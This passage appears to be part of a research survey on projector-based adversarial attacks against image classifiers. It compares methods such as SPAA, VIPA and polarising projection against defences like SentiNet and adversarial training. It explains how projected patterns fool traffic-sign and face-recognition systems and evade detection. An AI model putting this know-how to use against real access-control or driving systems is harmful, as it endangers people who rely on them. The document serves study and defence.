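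The threshold on d is a minimum, unlike the upper limit ε in the usual statement of the problem. The algorithm keeps strengthening a pattern that already fools the simulated classifier until d reaches the threshold, which provides a margin against errors in the simulation. Huang and Ling also tried minimising a weighted sum of the two losses, but this worked less well. One likely reason is that a single weight cannot suit both easy and difficult targets, whereas the alternating version reduces visibility only after the attack succeeds.

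The tests covered 13 set-ups and three classifiers, with ten targeted attacks and one untargeted attack for each combination. Each row of the table shows the average of the published results for the three classifiers.

| Method | Threshold on d | Targeted success | Untargeted success | L2 | ΔE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 5 | 61.3% | 94.9% | 6.4 | 2.70 | 0.937 |
| SPAA | 7 | 81.0% | 100% | 7.8 | 3.31 | 0.903 |
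| SPAA | 9 | 87.2% | 100% | 9.7 | 4.00 | 0.870 |
| SPAA | 11 | 89.7% | 100% | 11.5 | 4.65 | 0.841 |
| Digital attack, then projector compensation | – | 31.5% | 94.9% | 7.6 | 2.76 | 0.946 |
| One coloured square | – | 0% | 15.4% | 8.2 | 2.44 | 0.975 |

The gains from extra strength shrink quickly. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 adds 20 percentage points of targeted success and increases ΔE by 0.6, but raising it from 9 to 11 adds less than 3 points for about the same increase in ΔE. Targeted success also depends on the classifier. At the highest threshold, it was 98% on ResNet-18 but only 77% on Inception v3. Almost every untargeted attack worked, so untargeted success rates differ little between settings.

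The fifth row shows the adapted PerC-AL attack, which uses a separate network, CompenNet++, to find the projector image that should reproduce its result. SPAA's targeted success rate is almost twice as high at nearly the same ΔE. SPAA does not try to change areas that the projector cannot reach, and CompenNet++ blurs patterns where one object blocks the light to another.

The last row casts doubt on the metrics. It gives results for Nichols and Jasper's one-pixel search with the pixel enlarged to a 41×41 square, because a single pixel fooled none of the classifiers at this resolution. Huang and Ling describe the square as a strong, visible pattern, yet it has a better ΔE and SSIM than SPAA at every threshold. Both metrics are averages over the picture, so a small, obvious change has little effect on them. The square fills about 2.6% of the projector's image. If it filled the same share of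 the photograph, a ΔE of 40 inside it would add only about 1 to the average. The L2 error ranks the square between SPAA's second and third thresholds, so which method looks stealthier depends on the metric.

### OPAD and the least visible change

Gnanasambandam and colleagues conclude that an optical attack cannot be unnoticeable. In a digital attack, the smallest successful change depends only on how close the image is to the classifier's decision boundary, but in a projected attack it also depends on how the projector can change the surface's appearance.

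The argument uses the set Ω of changes that the projector can produce. The three input values at one pixel can lie anywhere in a cube. The projector's response curves turn this cube into a box, and the colour matrix V turns the box into a slanted one in the camera's colour space. The limit on visibility confines the attack to a ball around the grey-lit picture. The attack succeeds only if the part of the ball inside Ω crosses the decision boundary.

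Paint colour can make a projected attack more visible. Under the grey beam, the red paint from the colour calibration example reads 0.48 in red and 0.08 in blue, and the pattern can move red by only 0.30 and blue by only 0.05. Suppose a toy classifier recognises a stop sign whenever red exceeds blue by more than 0.10. The attack then has to narrow the gap from 0.40 to 0.10. A digital attack could lower red by 0.15 and raise blue by 0.15. The projector can raise blue by only 0.05, so it has to lower red by 0.25, which makes the largest change two thirds bigger. If the classifier required only that red exceed blue, the attack would have to close the gap completely. The projector can narrow it by at most 0.35, so the attack would fail however visible the pattern was.

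Gnanasambandam and colleagues claim that an attacker can use their method to determine exactly which objects can be attacked. This goes further than their analysis, which covers only linear classifiers. For a deep network, an attacker can measure Ω from photographs but has no formula for the decision boundary, and so still has to search.

One experiment tested attacks on a book at four strengths, with α, the limit on the change, set to 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. It took a stronger pattern to make the classifier label the book "pretzel" than "comic book". The paper describes both successful patterns as not too strong but still visible.

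A larger test used 64 targeted attacks, of which 31 succeeded. Success varied more with the object than with the classifier or the way the visibility limit was calculated. Besides the cardigan and the mug described earlier, the objects were a basketball, with 8 successes out of 16, and a teddy bear, with 3 out of 16. The two classifiers had 17 and 14 successes out of 32, and the two ways of calculating the limit had 16 and 15.

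Success depended on the target label as well as the surface. All three successes on the teddy bear were for the label "wool", and three of the mug's four were for "whiskey jug". Each object's surface was the same for every label, so optics cannot explain this pattern. The attack probably worked better when the object already resembled the target label, which also fits the difference between "comic book" and "pretzel".

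### A single colour over the whole scene

AdvCP, a 2022 method, casts one colour over everything. The projection has no fine detail and anyone can see it, but it needs hardly any geometric calibration, because moving an even patch of light by a few centimetres changes the lighting only at its edges. The attack is also black-box, and it has so few values to choose that a search can try a large share of the possible colours.

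"Adversarial Color Projection" reports a success rate of 100% indoors and 82.14% outdoors, compared with 97.60% in a digital test on ordinary photographs. The outdoor rate could come from as few as 28 trials, since 23 out of 28 is 82.14%. These rates are not comparable with SPAA's targeted results, because a coloured cast can push a classifier away from the correct label more easily than towards a chosen one. A useful comparison would be a lamp of a randomly chosen colour. If it succeeded nearly as often, the attack's search would add little. The spotlight experiments on robot arms suggest this may happen.

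Visibility is also harder to judge for a colour cast than for a fine pattern. ΔE is high because every pixel changes, yet people are used to coloured lamps, and their eyes partly adapt to the colour of the light. A bystander would certainly see the light, but might not suspect an attack. The authors argue that their method is stealthy by comparing pictures of it and other attacks. In *VIPA*, Han and colleagues rate its stealthiness as only medium.

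### VIPA's comparison from new viewpoints

For *VIPA*, Han and colleagues compared four methods on the same five scenes. They photographed each pattern from 20 viewpoints that the optimisation had not used, and tested every photograph on three classifiers (Inception v3, ConvNeXt v2 and a vision transformer). Three thresholds on d (4, 5 and 6) bring the total to 900 untargeted and 900 targeted trials for each method. The table averages the published results over the thresholds.

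| Method | Untargeted success | ΔE | PSNR | Targeted success | ΔE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58.33% | 1.74 | 38.6 dB | 7.22% | 1.78 |
| CAPAA | 56.89% | 1.64 | 39.2 dB | 18.78% | 1.66 |
| VIPA, a separate pattern for each classifier | 67.11% | 1.53 | 40.3 dB | 21.78% | 1.53 |
| VIPA | 74.89% | 1.58 | 40.0 dB | 32.00% | 1.56 |

VIPA has the highest success rates and is less visible than both older methods by these measures. At the lowest threshold, SPAA and VIPA have the same untargeted ΔE of 1.58, but SPAA succeeds in 57.67% of trials and VIPA in 71.33%. For targeted attacks at that threshold, SPAA succeeds in 8.00% of trials with a ΔE of 1.58 and VIPA in 32.33% with a ΔE of 1.57, so a stronger perturbation does not explain VIPA's advantage.

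VIPA's untargeted ΔE is almost the same at the three threshold settings (1.58, 1.58 and 1.59), so comparing them does not show how success changes with visibility, which was the purpose of the thresholds. The algorithm alternates much as SPAA's does, but it starts reducing visibility only when the attack reaches the required confidence on the least successful combination of classifier and viewpoint. Three classifiers and 18 viewpoints give 54 combinations, and at least one probably stays below that confidence through most of the 30 rounds, in which case the threshold on d would rarely have any effect.

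For VIPA, the runs at the three thresholds are therefore more like repetitions of one experiment. Its targeted success was 32.33%, 29.00% and 34.67%, which gives some idea of how much the rate varies by chance. SPAA's untargeted ΔE, by contrast, rises from 1.58 to 1.94 across the same thresholds.

VIPA also did worse with a separate pattern for each classifier than with one pattern shared by all three, which is odd because fooling one network should be easier than fooling three. A pattern that has to fool several networks may be unable to rely on details that only one of them responds to and that the real projection does not reproduce accurately. The shared patterns were also slightly more visible, which could explain a small part of the difference.

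Success also varied between scenes. When the object was a wardrobe and the target label was "barrel", VIPA succeeded in only 18.33% of trials, though SPAA (4.44%) and CAPAA (11.11%) did worse. There were only five scenes, and the 900 trials are not independent, because each set of 60 trials used the same pattern from different angles or on different classifiers.

Han and colleagues describe L∞ as the largest change in the picture, but their figures are too low for that. At the highest threshold, SPAA's untargeted L∞ is 3.28 and its PSNR is 37.50 dB, which corresponds to an RMSE of 3.40. The largest change in a picture cannot be smaller than the root-mean-square change, and averaging over many pictures does not alter this. The published figure is probably the largest of the three colour changes at each pixel, averaged over pixels. A low value therefore doesn't rule out a few conspicuous spots.

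### Whether better simulation removes the trade-off

A more accurate simulator lets an attacker use a weaker pattern, because the pattern needs less extra strength to make up for prediction errors. It also helps the attacker avoid changes that the projector cannot make. SPAA's higher success rate than the two-step method at nearly equal ΔE is the best evidence that a more accurate simulator reduces visibility, although the methods differ in more than their simulators.

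VIPA's lead over SPAA is weaker evidence that a more accurate simulator improves attacks. SPAA uses a simulator trained at one camera position, so testing it from 20 new positions puts it at a disadvantage. When Han and colleagues optimised VIPA for only one viewpoint, on three other scenes, its success rates were close to SPAA's. Most of VIPA's advantage probably comes from averaging over viewpoints, which its simulator makes possible, rather than from simulating each viewpoint more accurately. To measure the effect of accuracy, researchers would have to keep the viewpoint, classifier and ΔE the same and change only the simulator.

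Better methods succeed more often at a given level of visibility, but SPAA's results show that a higher success rate with the same method still requires a more visible pattern. Even a perfect simulator would only predict the effects of the limits of Ω more accurately, not remove those limits. For example, a projector would still be unable to turn red paint blue in a bright room.

### What the metrics leave out

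SPAA's and VIPA's scores measure the difference from the grey-lit scene, not from the scene with the projector off. Huang and Ling chose grey partly because their camera images would be too noisy in low light.

An attack can differ far more from the scene with the projector off than from the grey-lit scene. On the red paint with ambient light of 0.3, turning on a half-strength grey beam raises the three readings from (0.18, 0.03, 0.03) to (0.48, 0.08, 0.08), an RMSE of about 45 levels or a PSNR of 15 dB. An adversarial pattern could therefore score 40 dB against the grey-lit paint while its RMSE against the paint with the projector off was about 18 times as large. In a brighter room, the difference from the projector-off scene would be smaller, but the attack would also be weaker. SLAP's loss instead uses the sign with the projector off as its reference and penalises any difference from it.

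A grey reference is reasonable where people expect a projector, such as a museum display or a lecture. Elsewhere, a bystander may notice the beam, the fan or the lit rectangle on the wall before any detail of the pattern. The metrics also apply only to one camera at one exposure. Someone closer could see fine detail that the camera blurs, or might see the light come on, and the eye notices a change more easily than a steady difference.

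The comparisons of SPAA and VIPA rely on image metrics, but only tests with people can show what a bystander would notice. In ProjAttacker's user study, people ranked three attacks from pictures after being told what to look for. A better test would bring people into a room for an unrelated task and afterwards ask whether anything looked unusual. One group would have the projector off, another would have plain grey light, and a third would have the adversarial pattern. Comparing the first two groups would show whether people notice the projector, and comparing the last two would show whether they notice the pattern.

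How much an attack's visibility matters depends on who is watching. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who work in the industry and found that they considered visible but easy attacks more threatening than sophisticated, imperceptible ones. Cao and colleagues also note that most access-control cameras are unsupervised. Their attack lights a printed portrait with an ordinary coloured bulb so that a liveness check accepts it as a real face. It passed the liveness check more than 96% of the time and the complete recognition process 88% of the time.

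The survey asked about the threat to a business and did not test whether people notice the light. It also included the researchers' own attack, which is visible and easy to carry out, so they had a stake in the result. Still, the survey suggests that a low ΔE is a poor indicator of the danger at an unattended door. Visibility matters more for a road sign or a staffed entrance, where someone might see the light and intervene.

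### Light that looks plain to people

The trade-off arises because an ordinary colour camera records roughly what people see. *Fooling Polarization-based Vision using Locally Controllable Polarizing Projection* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) avoids it by attacking cameras that measure polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which people can hardly perceive. Such cameras help software to find glass or estimate the shape of objects. Li, Zhong and colleagues are a different group from those behind CAPAA and the attack on 3D scanners.

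A liquid crystal projector already controls polarisation. Inside it, a first filter lets through light that vibrates in one direction. The liquid crystal then rotates that direction by up to 90° at each pixel, and a second filter blocks part of the light according to

I = I₀ cos²θ

where θ is the angle between the light's polarisation and the second filter. This is how the projector makes some pixels darker than others. Li and colleagues removed the second filter. All the pixels then had the same brightness, and the pattern remained only in the direction of polarisation. To the eye, the projector appeared to cast even white light.

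The camera measures the light through filters at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. From these readings, the software computes the total intensity and two differences:

s₀ = (I₀° + I₄₅° + I₉₀° + I₁₃₅°) / 2

s₁ = I₀° − I₉₀°

s₂ = I₄₅° − I₁₃₅°

Suppose two neighbouring spots send equally bright light to the camera, one polarised at 0° and the other at 90°. The first gives readings of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the second gives 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. s₀ is 1 for both, so an ordinary camera would record no difference. But s₁ is +1 for the first spot and −1 for the second, the largest difference possible.

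The main attack was white-box and targeted PGSNet, a network that marks which parts of a picture are glass. Li and colleagues photographed each scene under 17 uniform polarised projections, then searched for the best one for each square of a grid. Because they used real photographs, they did not have to simulate how the surfaces reflect polarised light. They also placed the projector and camera together, which removed most of the alignment problem.

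Accuracy is the area where the predicted and true glass regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. It averaged 0.715 over 11 scenes under unpolarised light. The table gives the averages under polarised light.

| Side of each square, in pixels | Random pattern, projected | Optimised pattern, in simulation | Optimised pattern, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.509 | 0.200 | 0.422 |
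| 16 | 0.449 | 0.190 | 0.377 |
| 32 | 0.474 | 0.250 | 0.361 |

The largest squares were least effective in simulation but most effective on the real scene, probably because fine detail was lost in projection. Random patterns caused between 68% and 79% of the total drop, depending on the size of the squares. Much of the weakness therefore comes from how PGSNet handles unfamiliar polarised light, and an attacker could exploit it without optimising anything. In a second attack, a pattern on a flat background made another network estimate the shape of an object that was not there, such as a cube.

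Li and colleagues support their claim that the pattern is invisible with the physics of the projector and with photographs, but their main experiments did not test this with people. The claim should hold for someone looking at a matt wall, but it may fail for glass seen from the side. At an oblique angle, glass reflects one polarisation much more strongly than the other, so differences in polarisation could appear as differences in brightness. Polarised sunglasses would also reveal the pattern, much as a filter on the screen does in the paper. The white light itself is visible, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attack weakens in bright surroundings because the projector is dim.

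## Detection and defence

Lovisotto and colleagues tested three defences against their projections, using the two sign classifiers, Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN. SentiNet is designed to flag attacked images, while adversarial training and input randomisation are meant to help the classifier identify the sign correctly despite the attack. The first three results columns in the table give the percentage of frames in which the classifier missed the lit stop sign. The last column gives the percentage of attacked frames that SentiNet failed to flag with each of two filler patterns, random and checkerboard.

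| Network | Ambient light | No defence | Adversarial training | Input randomisation | Not flagged by SentiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gtsrb-CNN | 120 lux | 99.96% | 20.23% | 99.55% | 93.4% / 95.5% |
| Gtsrb-CNN | 180 lux | 90.53% | 23.57% | 90.02% | 93.2% / 93.7% |
| Gtsrb-CNN | 300 lux | 56.51% | 48.18% | 86.78% | 97.0% / 96.5% |
| Gtsrb-CNN | 440 lux | 56.34% | 40.24% | 82.96% | 95.8% / 96.3% |
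| Gtsrb-CNN | 600 lux | 12.79% | 10.91% | 51.37% | 95.3% / 95.3% |
| Lisa-CNN | 120 lux | 100% | 0.06% | 100% | 94.2% / 95.3% |
| Lisa-CNN | 180 lux | 99.95% | 0.88% | 99.90% | 100% / 100% |
| Lisa-CNN | 300 lux | 99.81% | 0% | 99.98% | 94.8% / 96.9% |
| Lisa-CNN | 440 lux | 98.44% | 0.59% | 99.95% | 100% / 100% |
| Lisa-CNN | 600 lux | 69.05% | 0.04% | 95.71% | 95.8% / 96.9% |

### SentiNet and the search for patches

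Chou and colleagues designed SentiNet in 2018 to detect printed patches. A patch covers only a small part of the image, so that part must have an unusually strong influence on the classifier's output. SentiNet finds the most influential region, cuts it out and pastes it onto harmless images. It then measures how many of those images get the same label as the suspect image, and how confident the classifier remains when meaningless filler covers the same area instead. A patch scores high on both measures, because its content changes the label but covering such a small area lowers confidence only slightly. SentiNet fits a curve to the scores of ordinary images and flags images whose scores fall outside it.

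A projection covers the whole sign. If the influential region is as large as the sign, the filler also hides most of each test picture and the classifier's confidence drops. If SentiNet cuts out only part of the pattern, that part may be too weak to change another picture's label. Lovisotto and colleagues found that their projections scored much like ordinary images. SentiNet missed more than 95% of the projections in 15 of the 20 combinations of network, light level and filler, and at least 93% in the rest.

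The results in bright light are less informative than those in dim light. Lovisotto and colleagues drew the frames at random from their videos, apparently including frames in which the attack had failed. At 600 lux the attack failed in most of the Gtsrb-CNN frames, and a failed attack leaves little for SentiNet to detect. They also replaced SentiNet's method of locating influential regions, because the original method produced a map of only 4×4 cells on these small networks. They do not report checking whether the modified version still detects printed patches.

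*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests natural-looking altered signs against ContraNet, which looks for a mismatch in meaning instead of a suspicious patch. ContraNet detected the altered signs without text but missed those with text. This check does not require the attack to be confined to a small area, so it may suit projections better than SentiNet does. However, these results are for altered signs and may not carry over to projected light.

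### Input randomisation

Input randomisation, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2017, resizes each picture by a random amount and adds a blank border before classification. This can disrupt a digital attack that depends on exact pixel positions. Lovisotto and colleagues enlarged the 32×32 input to at most 36×36 pixels, so the sign could shift by no more than 4 pixels, an eighth of its width. They had already used EOT to make their patterns work over a 3.6-fold range of sizes, so this small extra variation made little difference.

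In brighter light, the randomisation defence made the results worse. At 600 lux, Gtsrb-CNN missed the sign in 51% of frames with randomisation and 13% without it. Both figures come from the same videos, so a stronger projection cannot explain the difference. Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that the classifiers could not cope with the resizing because their original training images were not varied enough. Running the defence on a sign with no projection would show how many of the misses it causes by itself.

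### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data, with their correct labels. Lovisotto and colleagues generated these images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℒ(x, y))

Here x is the picture and y its correct label. They set ε to 0.2 and weighted the loss on the attacked pictures by 0.2. The training therefore used digital noise and no projected patterns. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise changes each one by 51 levels out of 255. This is far more than most digital attacks use, but a projector in a dim room can change the image even more.

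Training with attacked images reduced the share of missed signs at 120 lux from 99.96% to 20.23% for Gtsrb-CNN and from 100% to 0.06% for Lisa-CNN. It lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by only 0.39 and 0.35 percentage points, respectively.

However, Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison tested an adaptive defender but not an adaptive attacker. They had computed the patterns for the original classifiers and ran the old videos through the new classifiers. An attacker who knew the new weights would compute a new pattern, and the test does not show how well that would work.

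The full transfer table from Lovisotto and colleagues also casts doubt on whether the adversarial part of the training caused the improvement. It includes networks they retrained from scratch on ordinary images alone. The next table shows how often each version of Gtsrb-CNN missed the sign when the patterns computed for the original were projected onto it.

| Ambient light | Original network | Retrained on ordinary images | Retrained with adversarial images |
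|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 99.9% | 0.0% | 16.1% |
| 180 lux | 85.7% | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| 300 lux | 48.0% | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| 440 lux | 43.7% | 0.0% | 44.1% |
| 600 lux | 7.2% | 0.0% | 7.5% |

Ordinary retraining stopped the attack completely, while adversarial training stopped it only partly. Both retrained versions of Lisa-CNN also had a miss rate of 0.0% with every pattern in the table. Much of the apparent benefit of adversarial training may therefore come from changing the network's weights, so that a pattern computed for the old weights no longer works. The original networks' limited training data may also have made them unusually easy to fool.

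The remaining misses by the adversarially trained Gtsrb-CNN probably have little to do with the room lighting, because patterns computed for the other three networks never fooled it at the same light levels. Patterns made for the original Gtsrb-CNN did transfer to it, and Lovisotto and colleagues do not explain why.

Changing the weights and keeping them secret is not a dependable defence, because patterns often transferred between the two object detectors in dim light. A proper test would compute a new pattern for each retrained network and film it projected onto the real sign. It would also include other lit signs, because a network that labels too many signs as stop signs would have a low miss rate if tested only on stop signs.

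### Repairing the image before classification

Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that tested the coloured bulb, tested a defence called SafeSign in *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition*. SafeSign is designed for several kinds of light attack, including SLAP's. It repairs the image before it reaches the classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged.

During training, one network adds damaging noise to chosen blocks of ordinary sign pictures. A second network weighs the information in several damaged pictures and combines them into a single repaired picture. Its training loss depends on whether the sign classifier then labels the repaired picture correctly, so that picture need not look exactly like the original sign.

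The tests used three classifiers and 3,000 damaged pictures for each of four attacks (infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projections). SafeSign raised average accuracy by 54.8 percentage points to 94.7%, within 1.4 points of the accuracy on undamaged signs. Repairing undamaged signs changed accuracy by less than half a point. When Cao and colleagues instead trained the classifiers on all four attacks, accuracy was 13.8 points lower than with SafeSign. Accuracy levelled off at about 95% once the system had six pictures to combine.

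The results may not hold for a real projection, because the views are random pictures of the same type of sign. If the damage differs between them, one picture can supply what another has lost. But a projected pattern stays on the sign, so every frame from an approaching car shows much the same damage. The method also assumes that the system can correctly group pictures by sign type before it has recognised the sign. Cao and colleagues generated the damaged pictures themselves instead of filming lit signs, and they did not test an attacker who knew about SafeSign.

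Proposed hardware defences include barriers that block the beam and camera filters that remove infrared light. A filter would not help much against an ordinary projector, because the projector's light has the same visible colours that the camera needs to read the sign. Another proposal is to fit signs with radio transmitters, which would send the sign's information to the car without using the camera.

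### Brighter lighting

SLAP's indoor experiment also tested brighter lighting as a defence, although Lovisotto and colleagues did not present it that way. The 60-watt floodlight that weakened the attack at 600 lux stood less than 2 m from the sign. In one respect this is better evidence than the adversarial training test, because the researchers adapted the attack to the defence by computing new patterns for every light level.

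Lisa-CNN remained vulnerable under the extra light, and a stronger projector could cancel the benefit for the other networks. If an attacker put four times as much light on the sign, the defender would need 2,400 lux to keep the ratio of ambient to projected light that 600 lux gave in the experiment. This may be practical at a doorway but much harder along a road. The evidence for faces is weaker because Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the room light systematically.

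### Several cameras

A second camera helps only if its view differs enough from the first camera's. If two cameras on a car are 1 m apart, their views of a sign 18 m away differ by about 3°. SLAP's patterns worked at angles of up to 30° to either side, so the attack would probably work on both cameras. Cameras placed far apart around a room offer better protection, especially for solid objects, which look different from each side.

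View-invariant patterns weaken this protection. In one *VIPA* test, targeted success from a new angle was about 10% for patterns optimised for one view and 51% for those optimised for 18. Suppose an alarm sounds unless two cameras agree on the label. If the cameras failed independently, both would report the attacker's chosen label about 1% of the time with the single-view patterns and about 27% with the 18-view patterns. The true figures are probably higher, because some objects are easier to attack from every angle, but they cannot exceed the single-camera rates.

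VIPA's higher success rate for untargeted attacks is less informative about such a system, because one camera might report a jug while the other reports a bucket, and the disagreement would reveal a problem. The published averages do not show how often both cameras would make the same error. An alarm based on disagreement would also need to treat similar labels as equivalent to avoid false alarms. Han and colleagues did not test any defence.

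Two cameras can also measure depth, which helps against "phantom" attacks. Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe work by Nassi and colleagues on these attacks, which project a picture of a pedestrian or road sign to make a driver-assistance system react to an object that is not there. A depth check could reveal that the pedestrian is flat, but it would not help when a pattern is projected onto a real stop sign, because the sign's shape and distance are unchanged.

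### Agreement between frames

A system can resist brief attacks by requiring a longer run of frames to agree before it acts. In *GhostImage* (2020), Man, Li and Gerdes argue that a light needs to be on only briefly because a few altered frames can cause a wrong action.

Comparing frames would not stop a steady projection that works in nearly every frame. At 120 lux indoors, SLAP hid the sign from all four networks in at least 97% of frames, so nearly all frames would give the same wrong result. The comparison could still reveal the moment when the projector comes on, because the sign would suddenly change while its surroundings stayed the same. An attacker could avoid this by switching the projector on before the car arrives or by brightening the projection gradually. If the projector is on before the car arrives, the memory that Wang, Xie and colleagues found in commercial cars helps only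 if the car has already recognised the sign.

For face recognition, requiring agreement between images could make weak attacks much less likely to succeed. A pattern that matches in 1% of images succeeds about 95% of the time if the system accepts a single match in 300 images. If the system requires three matches in a row, the chance falls to about 0.03%. A genuine user who matches in 90% of images would still pass within ten images more than 99% of the time. These figures assume that images are independent, so the real benefit would be smaller, and a pattern that matches in almost every image would still succeed.

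### Checking faces for projected light

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that checks designed for photographs and masks will not work well against projected light, but they did not test any. ProjAttacker suggests the opposite, claiming an advantage in liveness detection, but does not report a pass rate.

A system with its own lamp could remove the projection by taking two photographs, one with the lamp on and one with it off. In the simple colour model, let F be the lamp's light. Subtracting one reading from the other gives

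r(a + p + F) − r(a + p) = rF

The room light a and the projected light p cancel out. For paint that reflects 0.6 of red light, a lamp that adds 0.4 gives a difference of 0.24, whatever the projector is showing. The system could recognise the face from this difference image and compare the image with the ordinary photograph to detect the projection.

This proposal is based on the colour model and has not been tested as a defence. It needs a camera with fixed exposure and no clipped pixels, and a face that stays still between the two photographs. An attacker could try to change the pattern when the lamp comes on, although random timing would make this harder. The lamp has to be bright enough for the difference to stand out from camera noise, so the method would suit a door or a phone better than a distant road sign.

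Software could look for the moiré bands that Jiang and colleagues found, which might be another sign of projection. How well this works would depend on the projector and camera, and ordinary screens or flickering lamps might cause false alarms.

When projected light prevents a system from detecting a face, security also depends on how the system responds. A lock that stays shut prevents impersonation, but a surveillance camera that ignores the person lets them avoid recognition. A staffed border gate could send anyone whose face it cannot detect to an officer.
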